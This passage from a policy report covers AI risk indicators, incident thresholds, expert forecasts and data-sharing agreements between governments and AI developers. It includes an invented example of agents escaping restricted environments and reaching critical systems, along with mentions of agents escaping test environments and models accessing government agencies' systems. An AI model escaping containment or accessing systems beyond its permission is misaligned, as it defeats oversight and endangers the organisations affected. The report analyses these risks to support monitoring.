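DSIT is a natural owner for the indicators because its AI risk register already includes loss-of-control scenarios. The National Situation Centre could help, since it draws on more than 700 datasets. The government has said it will require public bodies to share anonymised data with the centre on request. AI developers aren't public bodies, so DSIT would need an agreement with them or a new law to get task counts.

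Raising the review level reduces false alarms but makes it more likely that a real change will be missed. If incidents occur independently at an average of 20 a month, a level of 30 would produce a false alarm about once every four years, and a level of 28 about once every 19 months. Real incidents tend to cluster, because one fault can affect many users, so officials would have to adjust the level after collecting a year or two of data.

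Thirty incidents in a month should trigger an investigation, but without data on how widely agents were used, that count wouldn't show that they had become more dangerous. The emergency level doesn't depend on this data, because an agent that shuts down a hospital's systems requires a response however many other agents ran without incident that month.

### Catastrophes that leave no incident series

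A fair objection to indicators built from past incidents is that they give little information about the worst outcomes. A government would need about 290 years without a catastrophe to show from history alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of one in five years is below 5 per cent, the boundary between likelihood scores 3 and 4. AI would also have to stay the same throughout that period.

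Near misses can supply part of the missing evidence, because a catastrophe usually requires several failures in a row. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Assumption | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try to leave a restricted environment | 200 attempts | 200 |
| An agent gets out | 10% of attempts | 20 |
| It reaches a critical system | 5% of escapes | 1 |
| It causes a catastrophe | 1% of those cases | 0.01 |

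Good records would let officials measure the first two rows and perhaps the third. If escapes doubled, officials could double the final estimate without waiting for a disaster. The last row would still be a guess, and a tenfold error there would make the final estimate wrong by a factor of ten. The percentages also come from typical agents, but an agent capable enough to escape is probably better than average at breaking into the next system too, so this calculation could seriously understate the risk.

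Expert panels have to estimate what nobody can observe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. On the UK's scale, each of the 18 would score at least 4 for likelihood. The Strategist's article puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10 to 20 per cent over five years.

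These figures deserve attention, but they are hard to interpret. The study's examples of catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a wave of online fraud could conceivably cause losses on that scale without causing anywhere near a million deaths. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, so the overall probability that the experts had in mind may be much lower.

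A government could make such panels more accountable by also asking them to forecast next year's indicator readings. It would then learn which experts predict small events well, though this skill may not carry over to catastrophes.

When even experts can't give a useful range, the assessment should record "unknown", though officials may worry that this looks like a failure. A blank is easy to mistake for a low risk, and a made-up score of 3 would give ministers false confidence. Recording "unknown" is most useful when somebody has to act on it, as the sheet's rule for missing data requires.

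### Gaming, averages and slow updates

People who are judged by an indicator have a reason to influence it. A developer could classify fewer breaches as significant or put less effort into finding them. UK government departments have a similar incentive because they must prepare for the risks they score. A department might exaggerate a risk to win funding or play it down to avoid criticism.

No single indicator can prevent developers from under-reporting incidents, but several independent sources make it harder. If affected organisations report 40 incidents and developers' own reports include only 24 of them, officials know that developers missed or withheld at least 16. A fall in that overlap from one year to the next would justify an audit. It also helps to avoid fining a company merely because its incident count has risen.

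Composite scores can also hide disagreement and weakness. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other half at 40 per cent. The average is 20.5 per cent, which gives a likelihood score of 4, although no expert gave an answer between 5 and 25 per cent. Similarly, a resilience index can hide poor cybersecurity if excellent hospitals raise the total. A single score is convenient for comparing many risks on one chart, but the government should publish the components and the spread of expert answers beside it, because a minister deciding what to fund needs to know where the weakness or disagreement lies.

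AI is one of the fastest-changing risks, so slow updates are a more serious problem for it than for most. The UK updates its assessments of acute risks several times a year, but its main published assessment of AI is in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which the government describes as a snapshot. The government plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

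Monthly indicators could shorten the delay if they triggered a review of an assessment. When incidents reached the review level, the scenario's owner would have to reconsider it within weeks instead of waiting for the next edition. The indicators would also need revision as agents took on new kinds of work. Officials could review the definitions once a year and run the old and new versions side by side for several months.

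## Sharing data among governments, developers and civil society

A government that wants to count the tasks people give to AI agents has to ask the developers, because nobody else has the figures. Regulators, police forces, hospitals, campaign groups and other countries hold the records of harm. Nobody can calculate a national rate of harm until some of this information is shared.

| Flow | What moves | Authority | Who is left out |
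|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | Incident reports, summaries of use, results of safety tests | Law for grave incidents in the EU and California; mostly voluntary agreements for usage data | Countries with neither a law nor an agreement |
| Government to government | Test methods, expertise, early signs of risk | Agreements between AI safety institutes | Countries without an institute |
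| Agency to agency | Regulators' case records, anonymised statistics | Each country's own data-sharing rules | People harmed in ways that no agency tracks |
| Developer to developer | Weaknesses and lessons from incidents | Mostly goodwill | Small developers, people who run downloaded models |
| All of these to researchers and the public | Published totals, evaluators' reports, official papers | Mostly the holder's choice; freedom-of-information law for official papers | Anyone who wants to check a total against the underlying records |

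### What Australia's memorandum promises

On 1 April 2026, Australia's industry minister and Anthropic's chief executive signed a memorandum of understanding on AI (Australian Government, 2026). In its one clause on usage data, the two sides intend to cooperate by "drawing on Anthropic's Economic Index" to study AI's effects on productivity, the economy and society, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The clause does not specify a dataset or a delivery date, and the memorandum has no legal effect. Another clause provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute about new capabilities and risks, but no clause mentions incidents.

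Anthropic described the agreement in stronger terms, saying it "will share" Economic Index data with the government to help track AI adoption and its effects on workers. It also promised to share findings about its models' capabilities and risks, as it does with safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

Neither Anthropic nor the Australian government seems to have announced that any data has been delivered to the government, although this could have happened privately. Anthropic has, however, published usage figures. *How Australia Uses Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), which appeared as the two sides were signing their agreement, put Australia's share of worldwide Claude.ai traffic at 1.6 per cent, more than four times the share expected from its population. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the multiple had passed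 six by July, the highest of any country. Anthropic (2026) had already released Index data with country and region breakdowns in January. If "share" means releasing files like these, the Australian government has received only publicly available data.

Like the shares that developers publish elsewhere, these figures can't serve as a denominator. The multiple also compares Australians with everyone else, so if use per person fell by a third worldwide while Australians used Claude as much as before, the multiple would rise from four to six.

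Officials seem to have expected more detailed agreements to follow. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released 43 pages of papers under freedom-of-information law, including a briefing that compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate specific arrangements with Anthropic, for example on AI safety. In March, a senior official circulated a draft of the memorandum with a confidentiality deed. The department blacked out so much that readers can't tell what the deed was meant to cover. The papers predate the signing, so they don't show whether any data arrived afterwards.

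### Agreements with other developers and countries

Australia signed a memorandum with Microsoft three weeks later (Australian Government, 2026). Microsoft did not promise usage data, but it intends to work with the AI Safety Institute on overreliance and emotional dependency among users of companion chatbots. A health ministry could learn more about harm from that research than from the Economic Index. The Australian Government's *About the arrangements* explains that none of these agreements is legally binding and that they are about "signalling intent".

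Singapore's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to covering both use and harm. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company offered Economic Index data and planned exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. However, the exchanges on incident response may cover only methods, without notice of actual incidents. In South Korea, Anthropic and the science ministry plan to test models for safety in Korean and share information about AI-enabled cyber threats, according to CMOtech Asia.

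OpenAI's agreements focus more on investment. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) describes partnerships to speed up economic growth and improve people's lives. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a more than S$300 million agreement with OpenAI that centres on an applied AI laboratory.

The EU relies on law instead. Its AI Office can demand documents and request access to the most powerful models, but Constantin reports that it has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. A memorandum may bring information sooner than a legal demand, but the company can stop supplying it if its relationship with the government worsens. A government would be wise to have both, using the memorandum for routine data and the legal power when a company refuses.

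### Between governments, and between agencies

AI safety institutes also have agreements with one another. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) provides for cooperation between the two countries' institutes. Australia has a similar agreement with the UK, under which the institutes share expertise and try to identify risks early, according to GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. Institutes that test models can usefully exchange methods and results, but they have less information to share about everyday harm, because people report a cloned voice to the police and a biased loan decision to a regulator.

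News of an incident abroad still depends heavily on the developer. OpenAI's models accessed the systems of four Australian agencies in June 2026. At the end of September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company had named the agencies and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. Signing the same memorandum as Anthropic would not have required OpenAI to give an earlier warning. A clause requiring one would also have to let the recipient pass the warning on, because a safety institute that has promised to keep a breach secret can't alert the agency whose website an agent has entered.

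Several national agencies already track harm from products that may contain AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration monitors drugs and medical devices, and the road safety regulator tracks car defects. Castro, in *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, proposed that Congress have the US AI Safety Institute, then newly created within NIST, combine such records into a "supra-database". Each agency would keep its own database but note when AI caused a problem and which system was involved, and the institute would standardise these notes.

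This would spare companies a second report on the same event and use investigators who understand the product. But if an AI-controlled infusion pump injures a patient and a nurse, the medical regulator and the workplace safety regulator could each open a case, so they would need a shared case number. Harms outside every agency's remit would still be missing.

### Connecting use with harm

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should connect information about which products and industries use a model, what people do with those products, and what harm follows. They argue that governments should then link the findings to a remedy. They point to American drug regulation, where officials combine data on whole populations with individual doctors' observations and can respond by adding a warning label or withdrawing the drug.

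CV screening, one of their examples, shows why the connection matters. A rejected applicant complains to an equality regulator, which doesn't know how many people the software scored. The software's maker has that number but may not know that its competitors' products run on the same model. The company that hosts the model can see which products use it. If a few systems screen CVs for a large part of the economy, one biased model could shut the same people out of jobs at hundreds of employers.

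These organisations can learn a lot without exchanging a single CV. Suppose that the regulator upholds 60 complaints in a year in which the software scored three million applications, or 20 per million. Both sides then break their totals down by model version:

| Invented example | Applications scored | Complaints upheld | Complaints per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 2 million | 15 | 7.5 |
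| Newer version | 1 million | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 3 million | 60 | 20 |

The newer version draws six times as many upheld complaints per application, which is a good reason to investigate it. Each side needed to share only a few totals, provided both recorded the version, period and country in the same way. The regulator would need individual records only to find out why the newer version rejected particular people.

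The data points that Stein and colleagues suggest governments request from companies include these:

| Data point | What it could reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | How fast AI use is growing | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Volume by industry or region | Where the country relies too heavily on AI | Shows competitors where there are gaps in the market |
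| Purpose, such as CV screening or therapy | Which uses regulators should look at first | Shows competitors where there are gaps in the market |
| Extent of tool use | How far AI systems can act on their own | May reveal proprietary information |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse | Gives companies a reason to detect less, and may inform attackers |

Data on tool use come closest to the denominator that the UK lacks for AI agents, although they would count a web search and a bank transfer equally. Stein and colleagues advise governments to request one informative figure, analyse it and judge whether it was useful before deciding what to ask for next. This keeps officials from collecting data they don't have time to read.

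### Voluntary supply and legal duties

Britain's Office for National Statistics collects data through both voluntary sharing and legal compulsion. Payment companies voluntarily give it aggregated data, an arrangement that Stein and colleagues suggest as a model for data on AI use. The office can also compel businesses to answer its surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Voluntary sharing is less burdensome and more flexible, but the companies on the best terms with the government may provide the most information. A ministry that relies mainly on those companies could wrongly assume that their customers represent the whole population.

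Goldschlag recommends data-sharing agreements under which statisticians would match a developer's business customers with official records, then compare employment and productivity at businesses that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly. Statisticians would need to know who the customers are, so they couldn't do this kind of study in Australia with the Economic Index's anonymous totals.

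Matching data in a similar way could help assess risk. A health ministry could check whether hospitals that use AI heavily report more medication errors. It would have to allow for the possibility that those hospitals also keep better records.

In an economic policy framework for the United States, Anthropic (2026) calls for legal reporting requirements on AI companies, "including Anthropic", and the firms that use AI. The reports would cover deployment patterns and effects on workers, including how many people use AI and how intensively. The company concedes that one developer's data is incomplete. It also wants a small government unit to track AI through the economy sector by sector and flag early signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the framework, adds that statistical agencies need investment and better reporting to keep up.

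Anthropic has an interest in this proposal because it already produces an index of this kind, so a duty modelled on that index would probably cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Its proposed measures concern jobs and productivity, and a company could report them all without disclosing a single harmful conversation. Still, the proposal would bind Anthropic too, and it addresses the main weakness of voluntary supply, that the firms with the most to hide can decline. A government could adopt the duty but choose the measures itself, adding figures such as consequential actions taken by AI agents and the use of chatbots for medical advice.

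### Five ways to give access

The choice isn't only between secrecy and handing over the logs. Each of these designs gives up something different:

| Design | How it works | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | The developer releases counts in fixed categories | Individual users, if the groups are large | Rare harms, and the chance to check the counting |
| Tiered access | The public gets totals, vetted researchers get finer tables and investigators see logs | Sensitive details | Equal access, since somebody decides who qualifies |
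| Secure research room | Approved researchers analyse records on a controlled system, and staff check results before they leave | The records, which stay in one place | Speed, and researchers who can't get approval |
| Trusted intermediary | An outside evaluator sees confidential material and publishes conclusions | Trade secrets and dangerous details | The public's ability to judge the evidence |
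| Shared vulnerability list | A central body gives each known weakness a standard name and entry | Users, if developers hear of a weakness before attackers do | Information about how much harm occurred |

Published totals suit most indicators because a statistical office can repeat them every month. A secure research room is better for questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether people who ask a chatbot about debt later ask about suicide. Statistical offices already run such rooms for other confidential records. The difficult decision for AI is who runs the room. A developer can refuse researchers whose questions it dislikes, while a government would have to hold a large collection of its citizens' conversations. An independent host would avoid both problems but would need reliable funding and protection from hackers.

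Developers have recently favoured sharing safety information through intermediaries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators must hold no equity in the company they assess.

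How much evaluators may publish is still in dispute. Two days before that announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that an open letter in September, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

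An intermediary is only worth trusting if it can publish conclusions that the developer dislikes. A reasonable contract would let the developer remove specific technical details, such as the steps of an attack, and let the intermediary state how much the developer removed and whether the missing material changes the conclusion. Readers would then know when a reassuring report rests on evidence they can't see.

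Intermediaries might also share lessons between developers, who have little obligation to inform one another. METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its staff may recognise a weakness at one company that they have already seen at the other. Any confidentiality agreements they signed would determine whether they can disclose it.

A shared vulnerability list would be a more dependable channel. In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given known flaws standard names since 1999, with hundreds of organisations in 40 countries taking part. NIST collects the entries in a public database. Castro proposes either extending this system to AI models or building a separate one for them. If the same trick made five chatbots ignore their safeguards, all five developers could look up one entry instead of discovering the problem separately.

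Castro acknowledges that weaknesses in AI models differ from ordinary software flaws. A software company can often fix a flaw with an update, while a model's developer may only be able to make a failure less likely. Nobody can force an update onto a downloaded model. A detailed public entry on the list could therefore help attackers for years, so the list would need a restricted tier for the most dangerous details. Growth in the list would also be a poor indicator of risk, because it may only mean that more researchers are looking for weaknesses.

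### Objections and safeguards

Users face the greatest risk from a badly designed system. A government could use a programme set up to collect risk statistics to find people who criticise it or ask about an illegal abortion. The best safeguard is for the developer to count conversations in agreed categories and send officials only the totals. The government can also publish every request it makes. Stein and colleagues consider chat log analysis the most privacy-sensitive of their proposals. They want data-sharing agreements to be clear to users, and as few employees as possible to see personal data.

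Even totals can identify someone when they are compared. Suppose a developer tells one agency that 412 people in a region asked about addiction treatment, and tells another that 411 did when one village is excluded. An official with both totals can work out that one person in the village asked, and a neighbour might guess who. Rounding to the nearest ten prevents this by making both totals 410. But it also hides changes in rare harms, since six cases in one year and 14 in the next would both appear as ten. Agencies that receive data from the same developer should therefore coordinate their requests, and leave the analysis of rare harms to researchers working in a secure room.

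Published totals can also reveal companies' trade secrets. If only two developers serve an industry and the government publishes a total of 50 million conversations, the one that handled 30 million can work out that its rival handled 20 million. Statistical offices commonly withhold totals when so few firms contribute. AI has few large developers, so that practice could keep many of the figures a risk assessment needs from being published. The government could still use those figures internally and publish a growth rate or a total for a broader category.

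Also, some commercial secrecy probably does not deserve protection. Stein and colleagues suggest that limited publication could encourage useful competition by showing new firms where demand exists. They also warn that commercial interests came into conflict with public safety when governments offered full confidentiality for monitoring products after sale. Confidentiality should therefore cover a firm's raw figures but never a finding that its product is dangerous.

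Developers may worry that a regulator will use data they supplied for statistics to punish them. A safe harbour could protect candid incident reports, but usage data need a simpler rule. Regulators can send case records to the statistical office, but the office should not give regulators a company's individual return. If the published totals show a problem, the regulator can open an investigation and request evidence under its own powers. This would take longer, but firms would have less reason to distort their answers.

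Technical details of incidents could help attackers, but a risk assessment seldom needs them. For example, a minister has to know that agents escaped from 12 test environments this year but doesn't need to know how they did it.

### What civil society contributes

Civil-society groups have done much of the monitoring of AI in use. Stein and colleagues credit them and researchers with revealing incidents, misuse and harmful effects, although limited access to companies' information restricts what they can audit. Civil-society groups have also analysed public data to press for enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. People often tell a helpline or a union about a harm they would not report to a regulator. Anthropic makes a similar point about jobs, writing that workers and unions know things "that no dataset tells us".

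Independent monitoring needs funding. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and suggest that governments pay for outside research. But a group that depends on the government would find it awkward to challenge official figures, so a fund with its own board, or money from several sources, would be better.

To check an official rate of harm, an outside group needs the numerator and denominator for each period, the definitions behind them and a note of every change in method. It also needs to know how many cases officials withheld and why. Governments can publish all of this by default because none of it exposes a user or a trade secret. Freedom-of-information requests are a poor substitute, as the redacted Australian papers show.

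Checking whether a developer classified its conversations correctly is harder, because outsiders can't read them. Researchers can examine donated or collected chat histories, but only in small samples. A civil-society group could instead write its own test conversations and have the developer's classifier label them while an independent observer watches. Suppose clinicians write 100 conversations in which a chatbot handles a suicidal user badly and 1,000 in which it responds well. If the classifier catches 70 of the bad ones, the official count probably misses about three in ten, assuming the invented conversations resemble real ones. The 1,000 good responses would show how often the classifier raises false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when a harm is rare. The group should keep its conversations secret and replace them regularly, so that developers can't train the classifier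 to pass. A government could require a test like this before it accepts a developer's figures, since the test would cost little and wouldn't reveal any user's conversations.
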